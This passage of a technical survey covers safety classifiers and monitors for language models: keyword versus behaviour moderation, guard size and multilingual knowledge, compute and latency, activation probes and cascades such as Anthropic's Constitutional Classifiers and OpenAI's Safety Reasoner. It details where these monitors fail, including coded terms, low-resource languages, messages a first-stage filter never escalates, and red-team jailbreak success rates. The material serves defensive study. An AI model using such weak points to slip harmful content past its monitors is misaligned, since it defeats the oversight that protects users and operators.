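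Some wrong flags do more damage than blocking a message. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) discusses children who tell a chatbot about abuse at home. Children often say things like "my dad yelled at me", so a classifier sensitive enough to catch real disclosures would also flag thousands of ordinary complaints. Reporting them all would send many families into a child-protection system that already receives too many referrals. Even a correct flag can hurt the child if the service responds by blocking the message, since the child was telling someone about the abuse.

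### Judging words or judging what a message does

Sabadin and colleagues argue that moderation systems react to vocabulary when they should look at behaviour. On this view, the same flaw causes guards to miss harm, such as a politely worded threat, and to block harmless speech, such as a friendly use of a slur.

The best evidence for this comes from Twitch, a live-streaming platform. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, sent more than 107,000 comments to private test channels to see what Twitch's automatic filter would block. At its strictest setting, the filter caught 22% of the hateful comments overall and only 6% and 7% in two collections of implicit hate. When the researchers took 110 hateful comments that had passed and contained no slur, and replaced the neutral name of the group with a slur, the filter blocked all of them.

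Twitch's filter also blocked harmless uses of sensitive words. Shukla and colleagues had GPT-4o put 20 of these words and phrases into educational or supportive sentences, which Twitch's guidelines allow when the intention is clear. The filter blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The surrounding chat made no difference. Out of 100 hateful comments, the filter blocked the same 35 whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed with harmless ones.

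Twitch's filter is an extreme case, however. Language models given the platform's guidelines in a prompt did better on the same collections. Stranisci and colleagues found that their three guards' verdicts partly agreed with those of the sexual word list, with kappas between 0.25 and 0.50. The guards therefore respond to some of the same words, but their verdicts don't simply follow the list.

The reply to Sabadin and colleagues is that a guard can't assess what a message does unless it interprets the words correctly. If it interprets a coded term for suicide as a term for dating, it will classify the message as harmless, and better judgement won't correct the mistake. De Kock and colleagues provide some direct evidence that vocabulary matters. They trained a small classifier on unlabelled posts from the forums before training it to detect hate speech. Posts from the white-supremacist forum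 improved its detection of hatred towards immigrants, and posts from the misogynist forum improved its detection of hatred towards women. Because the posts had no labels, they could teach the classifier how people on the forums write, but not what counts as hate speech.

The eleven-language test also supports the reply. Guards that could often tell implicit hate from similar but harmless sentences in English performed close to chance in romanised Hindi, so their ability to judge what a sentence does broke down in a language they processed poorly.

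Every system in Chance and Chang's audit had probably encountered the three slurs many times in training, but familiarity with the words was not enough to separate reclaimed from derogatory use reliably. Adding definitions of both uses to the prompt raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems but lowered it for two others. The models that explained their decisions repeated the definitions' wording whichever label they chose, even though they did not apply the distinction reliably.

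Each side is right about some messages. A guard needs vocabulary for coded terms, and better judgement for polite insults and educational uses of a slur. Identifying reclaimed slurs and grooming often requires information outside a single message, such as who wrote it or what came before. Supplying that information helps, but doesn't catch everything. In the Roblox comparison, gpt-oss-120b read 50 messages at a time, with examples in its prompt, and still missed 29% of the unsafe conversations.

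## What a larger guard adds and what it costs

A larger guard usually recognizes more things that appear rarely in training data, such as a local scam, a coded word or an expression from a language with little text online. Standard English tests hardly measure this ability, so small guards often score as well as much larger ones. A larger guard also needs more computation for every message, even those that contain nothing obscure.

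### Rare facts and model size

A model's size limits how many facts it can store in its parameters. It has to have stored the fact that a Chinese man may take a green hat as an insult, because it can't work that out from general knowledge the way it can work out the answer to a sum it has never seen.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) put the limit on what a model can store at two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. A model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also found that capacity grows in proportion to size, but models came close to their limit only after about 1,000 passes over the same facts.

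By these figures, even a small guard can store a lot of slang. If a list of 100,000 coded terms and taboos takes 200 bits per entry, it would need 10 million parameters, less than 2% of the smallest Qwen3Guard. But a model sees most of these terms only a few times in general training, and everything else in the data competes for the same parameters.

For models trained on ordinary data, the best recent measurement is in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026). Its test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many of them about the founding years of institutions or the research fields of little-known computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points of accuracy.

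The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts. A tenfold increase in model size added 7 points at the easiest level, 28 and 30 at the third and fourth, and 2 at the hardest. Part of this pattern follows from how Li sorted the questions. The third level, for instance, contains facts that a 32-billion-parameter model got right and a 7-billion-parameter one got wrong. But these are also the facts that matter for a knowledge gap, because a large screened model gets them right and a typical guard doesn't. Both mostly get the hardest facts wrong.

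Newer models don't seem to know more rare facts than older ones of the same size. Small models have become much better at reasoning, and if their factual knowledge had improved at the same rate, scores on Li's test would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from zero. Reasoning before answering added only 2.3 points on average and nothing at the hardest level. Next year's 8-billion-parameter guard, or a version that reasons step by step, therefore probably won't know many more obscure expressions.

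A guard can sometimes infer the meaning of a slang word from the rest of the message, which it usually can't do with a founding year. Size is only a rough guide to knowledge, since some models in Li's test scored as well as others three times as large. The choice of training text probably explains some of this variation.

### Languages compete for the same parameters

A model of fixed size usually gets worse at each language as its developers add more, an effect known as the curse of multilinguality. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, Rahbar (2026) trained a tiny model to standardize online spellings such as "tmrw", the sort of text that guards often misread. On a scale where 0 means no better than leaving the text alone and 1 is perfect, the model averaged 0.32 when it learned two languages and 0.19 when it learned twelve. Its English score fell from 0.38 when it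 learned only English to 0.09.

Each language kept all of its training text as others were added, so a shortage of text doesn't explain the drop, although the model may have made fewer passes over each language's text. The averages leave out Spanish and Italian, where the model always did more harm than good. The model has only 1.5 million parameters, about 1/400 as many as the smallest Qwen3Guard, so the drop would probably be much smaller in a real guard.

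In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) found across 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, that the penalty shrinks as models grow and depends on which languages share the model. They scored how much training on one language helps or hurts another, with zero meaning no effect. Language pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39. Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language in the comparison.

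Developers can also add parameters without adding much computation. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained some models on 12 languages and others on 200, with the same amount of text per language, and measured how well they predicted the next token in the original 12. Increasing the number of languages to 200 lowered the typical probability of the correct token by about 8% in ordinary models and by about 1% in models with 32 experts, which need about the same computation per token.

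On text from outside the training collection, the experts removed between 20% and 62% of the penalty, compared with 83% on text from the same collection. The main experiments also used models with fewer than 600 million active parameters (those used for each token). But Li's results suggest that adding experts helps with rare facts too, since a mixture-of-experts model's total parameter count predicted its score better than its active parameter count did. A mixture-of-experts guard could therefore cover more languages and more obscure facts with little extra computation per message, as long as the operator has enough memory to hold all the experts.

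An average can stay steady while most of the individual languages get worse. When Dag and colleagues went from 50 languages to 200, they needed 1.92 times the computation to bring the average for the original 50 back to its earlier level, and 32 of the 50 were still worse off than before. A model trained with 2.32 times the computation matched or beat the old result in all 50. A guard developer who adds languages should therefore publish the score for each language.

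The competition may not be inevitable. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity a model needs to represent languages well grows only with the logarithm of their number, so going from 100 languages to 1,000 takes about as much extra capacity as going from 10 to 100. The paper still finds a penalty in practice, which depends on the data and computation used. Better training might therefore reduce the penalty, but it still affects current guards.

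### Small guards on standard tests

GLiGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, nearly matched the best large guard on responses, as it had on English prompts. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 82.7 over four sets of responses, behind only the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 84.1. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 66.5.

Faulty labels may make some of these scores look closer than they should. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed GLiGuard's errors and found many where the guard was arguably right and the test label wrong. For example, one test labels a request to find a hit man as safe. Even a perfect guard loses points on such items, which leaves less room for a better guard to score higher. The false alarms that were GLiGuard's own mistakes came mostly from words like "punish" and "charge" in harmless sentences.

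A separate family of small guards with a similar name shows more clearly what a small model lacks, because its developers tested it in English and other languages. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) compared three versions of their guard with larger ones. The table shows the largest version, Omni, and four of the other guards.

| F1 | Parameters | Plainly harmful English requests | Mixed English prompts | Multilingual prompts | Multilingual responses |
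|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 0.2B | 99.7 | 79.8 | 71.7 | 58.9 |
| WildGuard | 7B | 99.5 | 81.5 | 74.7 | 66.1 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8B | 100.0 | 86.4 | 85.8 | 79.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 95.3 | 71.5 | 62.4 | 54.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20B | 99.2 | 82.2 | 82.9 | 74.8 |

Omni is 0.3 points behind YuFeng-XGuard on plainly harmful English requests, 7 points behind on mixed English prompts, 14 behind on multilingual prompts and 20 behind on multilingual responses. The multilingual test is PolyGuard's, which was translated from English, so the difference could be larger on text that native speakers wrote. Llama Guard 4 has about 60 times as many parameters as Omni but scores lower in every column, so size alone doesn't produce a good guard.

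### When the smaller version of a guard wins

Comparing two sizes of the same guard should remove some of the effects of differences between developers. Two studies from 2025 did this and found cases where the smaller version scored higher.

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on examples from eight fields, including finance, law and social media. (The test set is unrelated to the PolyGuard guard.) They concluded that scale alone doesn't guarantee better moderation, but this conclusion rests on only two pairs of guards, each a smaller and a larger version. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an average F1 of 48.5, compared with 42.3 for the 8-billion-parameter version. IBM's Granite Guardian scored 77.4 with 3 billion parameters and 74.9 with 5 billion.

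The small Llama Guard's higher average score means little, because it performed at about chance level. Half the examples are unsafe, and in every field the guard caught between 44% and 53% of those, while only about half of its flags were correct. The larger version scored lower on average mainly because it missed many unsafe examples, but it was much better in cybersecurity, with an F1 of 81.6 against the small version's 51.8. The small version did far better on the general English prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench than it did here, so its results here may reflect how the researchers ran it more than its size.

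The two Granite guards differ partly in how readily they flag. Judging from their scores on private messages in social media, the smaller one caught 82% of violations and wrongly flagged about 48% of safe examples, compared with 66% and 23% for the larger one. Their F1 scores are almost equal, at 71.1 for the smaller guard and 69.5 for the larger. In finance and law, flagging more readily helped the smaller guard, which caught many more violations and added fewer false alarms.

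Kang and colleagues left out a third pair, the two sizes of ShieldGemma, because both performed poorly. In their full results, the 9-billion-parameter model had a higher F1 than the 2-billion-parameter model in every field.

The second study found the opposite for ShieldGemma. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on 1,445 English prompts, many of them attempts to get around a model's safety training. The last row shows calculated results for a hypothetical guard that flags every prompt.

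| | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 5.7% | 62.4% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 4.1% | 54.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 57.6% | 35.9% | 59.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 2.7% | 48.4% |
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 64.7% |

Nearly two thirds of the prompts are harmful, so overall accuracy favours guards that flag many prompts, and flagging every prompt would have scored higher than all four guards did. If harmful and harmless prompts counted equally, the small Llama Guard would score 61% and the large one 60%. On a service where only 1% of messages are harmful, the small one's overall accuracy would be 64% and the large one's 97%, although the large one would still miss most of the harmful messages.

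The small ShieldGemma's advantage is more convincing, since it caught 13 points more harm and its false alarm rate was less than two points higher. Young suggests that larger guards may memorise patterns in their training data instead of learning what makes a request harmful. But the result also depends on how the instructions are worded. Across the seven formats Young tried, the small ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a much wider spread than the 8-point difference between the two sizes.

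### Why size matters on some tests and not on others

A small guard can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions in plain English if it has good labelled examples and a sensible cut-off, because the task doesn't require rare knowledge. But in the Southeast Asian and eleven-language tests, a larger guard from the same family often did much better on local taboos and other languages. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their test lacks region-specific risks, because most of the policies behind it come from Western institutions and global platforms.

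High scores on public tests can also reflect a guard's familiarity with those tests. Of Young's prompts, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard 8B correctly classified 91.0% of the published prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The new set contains a larger share of harmful prompts, but that explains little of the drop, because Young's figures imply that the guard caught about 90% of the harmful prompts in the published collections and at most 36% of those in the new set.

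Missing vocabulary can't explain the drop either, because the new prompts are mostly in everyday English and present harmful requests as ordinary business or research tasks. Young suspects that guards have trained on the public tests or on very similar prompts. A small guard can learn the patterns in those prompts as well as a large one can, which is another reason the two nearly tie on public tests. There is also no sign that a larger guard would handle the new prompts better. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 classified 51.0% of them correctly and the 8-billion-parameter version 24.8%, although almost all of the new prompts are harmful, which again favours the version that flags more.

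Training can change a guard as much as size does. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Llama Guard on rules for Instagram. Average F1 rose from 0.29 in the first generation to 0.61 in the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. F1 on hate speech peaked at 0.78 in the third generation and fell to 0.73 in the fourth, even though the fourth is larger. An operator choosing between two sizes should therefore compare them on its own users' languages and subjects, with cut-offs set to give both the same false-positive rate.

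### Computation per message

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it processes. Suppose a screened model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, and the prompt and response are 500 tokens each. The screened model processes 1,000 tokens, while the guard processes 1,500 because it checks the prompt first and then reads the prompt and response together.

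| | Operations per token | Operations per exchange | Share of the screened model's computation | Expected shortfall on Li's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B guard | 2 billion | 3 trillion | 3% | 48 points |
| 8B guard | 16 billion | 24 trillion | 24% | 33 points |
| 27B guard | 54 billion | 81 trillion | 81% | 25 points |
| Screened model | 100 billion | 100 trillion | | |

The last column applies Li's 16 points per tenfold increase to total parameters, so it is only a rough estimate. The 27-billion-parameter guard would nearly double the computation for each exchange because it uses all its parameters for every token, while the screened model uses a twentieth of its own. The guard would still store far fewer rare facts than the screened model. A mixture-of-experts guard with 27 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, would need only 9% of the screened model's computation, though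 it would use as much memory as the ordinary version.

Reading a 500-token written policy at each check raises the 8-billion-parameter guard's share from 24% to 40% and the largest guard's from 81% to 135%. Software can avoid most of this increase by saving and reusing its work on the policy text, which stays the same between checks.

Giving a separate guard more computation narrows the gap but does not guarantee that the guard will catch everything. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no prompt filter running much faster than the model can detect every harmful prompt.

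### Waiting time and hardware

The number of operations is a poor predictor of how long a user waits, because a language model processes a whole message at once but generates its verdict one token at a time. Zaratiana and colleagues timed several guards, all on Nvidia A100 graphics processors.

| | Time for a 64-token text | Time for a 1,024-token text | Texts per second, in batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
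| GLiGuard 0.3B | 26 ms | 73 ms | 253 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 426 ms | 486 ms | 19 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 85 ms | 314 ms | 20 |

ShieldGemma was five times as fast as Qwen3Guard on short texts, despite having more than three times as many parameters. It was faster because it outputs a single "yes" or "no", while Qwen3Guard generates a longer verdict. Its advantage shrank on long texts, where processing the input takes up more of the time.

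At these rates, screening 1,000 texts of 256 tokens every second would take 4 processors with GLiGuard and more than 50 with either of the others. This probably overstates the difference, because Zaratiana and colleagues ran the two larger guards with a general-purpose software library, and programs designed for heavy traffic are usually faster.

Minko and colleagues also found large differences in speed between guards of similar size. On the same type of processor, WildGuard, with 7 billion parameters, took 0.744 seconds per request, while YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion, took 0.051. The fastest version of GLiNER Guard took 0.019 seconds, which made it 39 times as fast as WildGuard but less than three times as fast as YuFeng-XGuard. An operator that finds a large guard too slow could first check whether the guard can give a shorter verdict.

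How much of the delay users notice depends on whether the guard checks prompts or responses. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with Nvidia, which develops guards itself, notes that a prompt check can run while the main model is working. Checking a response may mean holding back the text until the check is finished. The extra delay from a larger guard is therefore less noticeable on prompts, where slang and dialect are also most likely to appear. Blocking a harmful prompt can also save the cost of generating an answer, but when nearly all messages are harmless, these savings cover very little of the guard's cost.

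## Using the screened model's own knowledge and escalating to larger guards

A separate guard must recognise a slang term or a Swahili threat with its own parameters, even though the screened model will process the same text with far more parameters. A probe avoids this duplication by reading the screened model's activations, so it can use whatever information about the text they already contain. A cascade also saves computation, by running a large guard only on messages that a less compute-intensive check flags. Anthropic uses probes and cascades together.

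### How a probe reaches a verdict

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, to represent each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Developers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text and leave the screened model unchanged.

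This produces a score for every token, but the operator needs one verdict per message. Averaging all the scores works poorly on long prompts, because one dangerous sentence barely changes the average. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, uses a moving average instead. At each token, the new average is half that token's score plus half the previous average. The message's score is the highest value the average reaches. The token scores below are invented.

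| | Token scores | Moving average | Message's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One isolated high score | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.48, 0.29, 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Several high scores in a row | 0.1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.05, 0.43, 0.66, 0.78 | 0.78 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, the probe ignores the isolated high score and flags the other message.

Probes take very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many. The probe can also run while the model is writing, so it adds almost no delay.

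But probes require access to the screened model's activations, which an operator doesn't have if it receives only text from another company's model. Each new screened model also needs a new probe, whereas a separate guard can stay in place when the model changes.

### Probes compared with separate guards

Cunningham and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The separate classifiers were smaller models from the same family as the screened model. The study also tested retraining a copy of the screened model's last layer as a classifier, which reuses the computation of all the earlier layers. The table lists the classifiers from best to worst at detecting harmful prompts, although the top two were about equal.

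| | Computation added to the screened model's |
|---|---|
| One retrained layer | 4.25% (illustrative) |
| Separate classifier | 25% |
| Separate classifier | 9% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Separate classifier | 2% |
| Separate classifier | 0.6% |
| Probe with a plain average | 0.1% |

Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential, so the compute figures for the probes and the retrained layer are proxies for the real ones. Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement.

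The retrained layer did better on unfamiliar kinds of prompt than its fit to the training data suggested. Cunningham and colleagues attribute this to the larger model underneath, which is consistent with a guard benefiting from the screened model's knowledge. But detecting requests about biological weapons mostly requires scientific knowledge, and although the training prompts included several languages, the study doesn't break its results down by language.

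Probes also do well on general safety tests. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a slightly more complex probe, a neural network with 12.6 million parameters, on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its F1 was 83.5 on one test of harmful prompts, compared with 81.9 for WildGuard and 77.3 for Llama Guard 3. On a test of responses, it scored 82.7, while WildGuard scored 84.4 and the best guard scored 89.9. The probe's training examples came from the same collections as the tests, which gives it an advantage over guards without such training.

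A probe can even predict whether the screened model will answer a harmful request or refuse it. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using only activations from the prompt. Among harmful requests, it separated those that led to unsafe responses from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.973. Other language models supplied the labels, so the probe may share some of their mistakes. Such a probe could identify the harmful requests for which a guard matters most.

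### How probes improve with model size and labels

Wu and Wei (2026) measured how much probes improve as the underlying model gets larger in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. The six tasks included detecting harmful requests, violations of a written policy and false statements. Every example has a near-identical twin with the opposite label, so a probe can't succeed by reacting to suspicious words. In one pair from the false-statement task, the statements differ in whether a man served in the United States Army or the Marine Corps.

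The study defines a probe's error as 1 − AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfect probe. For the Qwen2.5 models on the truth task, with a million labels, the error closely follows

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives an error of 0.15 for a model with 1 billion parameters, and each doubling of size lowers the error by about 14%. The measured error fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion.

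This task is probably the closest of the six to a knowledge gap. Nothing in the wording shows which branch of the armed forces is right, so the probe depends on the model having learned the fact.

Larger models also need fewer labels. With D labels, the error is roughly

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches E(N). With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of 0.44 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, barely better than guessing, and 0.18 for the largest. The formula is approximate and was off by as much as 0.115. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the smallest needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best error, and the largest needed 240.

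That difference could matter a lot for a language or community with few labelled examples. But Wu and Wei didn't vary language, so they don't show whether 240 Hausa labels would help as much as 240 English ones. Each doubling of model size lowered the error by 24% for the Qwen3.5 family but by only 7% for the Ministral 3 family. The formula for model size fitted least well on policy violations, probably because the labels for that task were less reliable.

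Probes on mixture-of-experts models performed like probes on ordinary models whose size was between the mixture model's active and total parameter counts, but closer to the total. A probe therefore seems to benefit from most of the knowledge stored in such a model, including knowledge in experts that a given token doesn't use.

A simple probe can work better than a more elaborate one when labels are scarce. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a probe that read one layer at the last token beat one that read every layer at every token when there were fewer than about 9,100 labels. An operator with a few hundred examples in a new language should probably start with the simple probe.

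### What a cascade costs

The cost of a cascade is

total cost = first stage + f × second stage

where f is the share of harmless messages that the first stage escalates, or passes on to the second. The formula leaves out harmful messages because they make up a negligible share of most traffic.

Suppose a probe adds 0.1% to the screened model's computation and escalates 5% of harmless messages to a guard as large as the screened model. The guard would add 100% if it processed every message, but the cascade adds 0.1% + 5% × 100%, or 5.1%. With a guard a quarter as large, the cascade adds 1.35%. The operator can therefore use a much larger guard than it could run on all traffic.

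In the 2025 Anthropic study, cascades starting with a probe or a retrained layer used less than a tenth of the compute of the largest classifier, without a significant loss of detection. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The two stages made different mistakes, and the first stage removed more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

The saving shrinks when the first stage escalates more messages. In a test by Li and colleagues, a cascade had to escalate 35% of messages to keep 99% of the second stage's AUC. Harmful requests were far more common in that test than in ordinary traffic, so a deployed cascade would probably escalate a smaller share.

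### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that language models generate from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The successor requires about 1% more computation and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

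The successor first runs a linear probe on the screened model's activations during every exchange. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score for an escalated exchange is a weighted average of the probe's and classifier's scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. A false alarm from the probe alone uses some extra computation but doesn't block anyone.

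An intermediate version shows how much compute the probe saves. Its first stage was a separate classifier that used about a third as much compute as the second stage, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this version took 0.33 + 10% × 1, or 0.43 units, and the first stage used over three quarters of that. With a probe that uses almost no compute and 5.5% escalation, the total is about 0.055 units, or an eighth as much. Cunningham and colleagues report the same eightfold saving.

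They also paid people to try to defeat each version. The table counts the serious failures these testers found, meaning methods that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| | Computation (first generation = 100) | Serious failures found | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
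| One classifier reading prompt and response together | 150 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a separate first stage | 27.8 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is clear, but the other improvements are less certain. Testers found one failure in 198,000 attempts on the probe version. They would have found one or two at the failure rate of the cascade with a separate first stage, so the result doesn't show that the probe version is safer. The probe also doesn't explain most of the drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because the rebuilt first generation refused only 0.073% of queries. The probe version refused slightly more queries than the two versions before it.

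The probe and the separate classifier ranked test exchanges less similarly than two separate classifiers did, and combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. If the same holds for unfamiliar vocabulary, each could catch some of the expressions the other misses. So far the evidence comes only from attempts to get information about weapons.

Google has also added probes to Gemini models in public use, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

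### OpenAI's fast classifiers and reasoning guard

OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal guard, the Safety Reasoner, assesses. The Safety Reasoner reasons from a written policy and is a counterpart of the public gpt-oss-safeguard models. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on those models says that reasoning about all of a platform's content would take too much time and computation. In some cases the Safety Reasoner runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still step in if the guard finds a violation.

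The reasoning guard is more flexible than a conventional classifier but not always more accurate. In one internal test, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once and got credit only if every verdict was right. The Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

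The report's multilingual results come from MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam professionally translated into 14 languages. The scores below are percentages of correct answers at the highest reasoning setting.

| | Spanish | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 63.5 | 52.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 85.3 | 81.6 | 72.7 | 60.2 |

Yoruba and Swahili have the lowest scores of the 14 languages. The larger model leads by 3 points in Spanish but by 8 or 9 in those two. More reasoning helps a little, raising the larger model's Yoruba score from 55.7 at the lowest setting to 60.2 at the highest.

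OpenAI points out that this exam doesn't directly test content classification, and a model that scores higher on it may not classify content better. When Abdullahi and colleagues tested both models on African-language conversations, the smaller one did better. OpenAI's report also gives no results by language for the fast classifiers, which determine whether a message reaches the reasoning guard.

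### Messages that never reach the larger guard

If the first stage doesn't recognise an expression as suspicious, the second stage never reads it, even if it would have understood it. A cascade's recall is therefore the share of harmful messages that the first stage escalates, multiplied by the share of those that the second stage flags. The percentages below are invented.

| | Harmful messages escalated | Flagged after escalation | Caught overall |
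|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98% | 95% | 93% |
| A language the first stage reads badly | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| The same language, with a perfect second stage | 40% | 100% | 40% |

Replacing the second stage with a perfect guard raises recall by only four points. The problem is also easy to overlook, because a first stage that recognises little in a language may escalate few inputs, making the cascade look efficient and its false alarms look rare.

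A first-stage classifier can perform an easier task than judging whether a message is harmful. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage of one OpenAI system only identifies whether the content is related to biology. Recognising a topic takes less understanding than judging an intention, so this approach may work better in languages the classifier handles poorly. It doesn't help when a coded term hides the topic.

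For unusual language, a probe looks like a better first stage than a small separate classifier because it can use all of the screened model's knowledge. Developers usually fit a probe's weights on English examples, so whether it uses that knowledge depends on how well those weights work on activations from other languages.

### Testing English-trained probes in other languages

Aziz and colleagues report the most encouraging results. Their measure of harmfulness carried over to most low-resource languages, though with lower scores. One or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless text in the new language often improved the cut-off. On Gemma 2 9B, adding examples from one low-resource language worked about as well for other low-resource languages (average F1 0.908) as for the language itself (0.912). On Llama 3.1 8B, it worked much less well for the other languages (0.628 against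 0.804).

Another approach is to find layers that represent different languages in similar ways. *OMNIGUARD* (2025) describes a classifier built on such layers that averaged 86.2% accuracy over 53 languages. When Aziz and colleagues retrained it on the same examples as their own simpler classifiers, the simpler classifiers did about as well or better.

But these results may depend on easy test prompts. Balani and Panda (2026) trained probes only on English and tested them in nine other languages in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. One version of the test used blunt harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and the other used XSTest, where the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones.

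| AUC | Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary harmless prompts | Qwen2.5 7B, look-alikes | Aya Expanse 8B, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The probe seems to work in every language when tested with ordinary harmless prompts, but with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, it is much weaker in Telugu and Swahili and close to guessing in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harm is weaker in these languages, so changing the cut-off isn't enough.

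Machine translation may account for part of the drop. Many harmless XSTest prompts depend on English double meanings, such as "killing" a computer program, and a literal translation can make them sound violent. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English. Quality was almost equal for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, yet the AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu, 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but this check could miss overly literal translations, since a literal translation of "kill" would also translate back into the right English word.

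The weakness matters less in a cascade than in a probe that blocks messages directly. If a Telugu probe gives high scores to both a violent request and its harmless look-alike, the cascade escalates both, and a second stage that handles Telugu well can tell them apart. Escalating the harmless requests raises f. The cascade still fails if the violent request scores below the cut-off, which can happen even when the probe has a high AUC on ordinary prompts.

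Two other studies point to limits that a new cut-off won't overcome. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, probes trained on English often gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe, though the probability was much higher for Swahili on Llama. Having native speakers rewrite the prompts to fit local culture changed the models' internal signal far less than the choice of language did.

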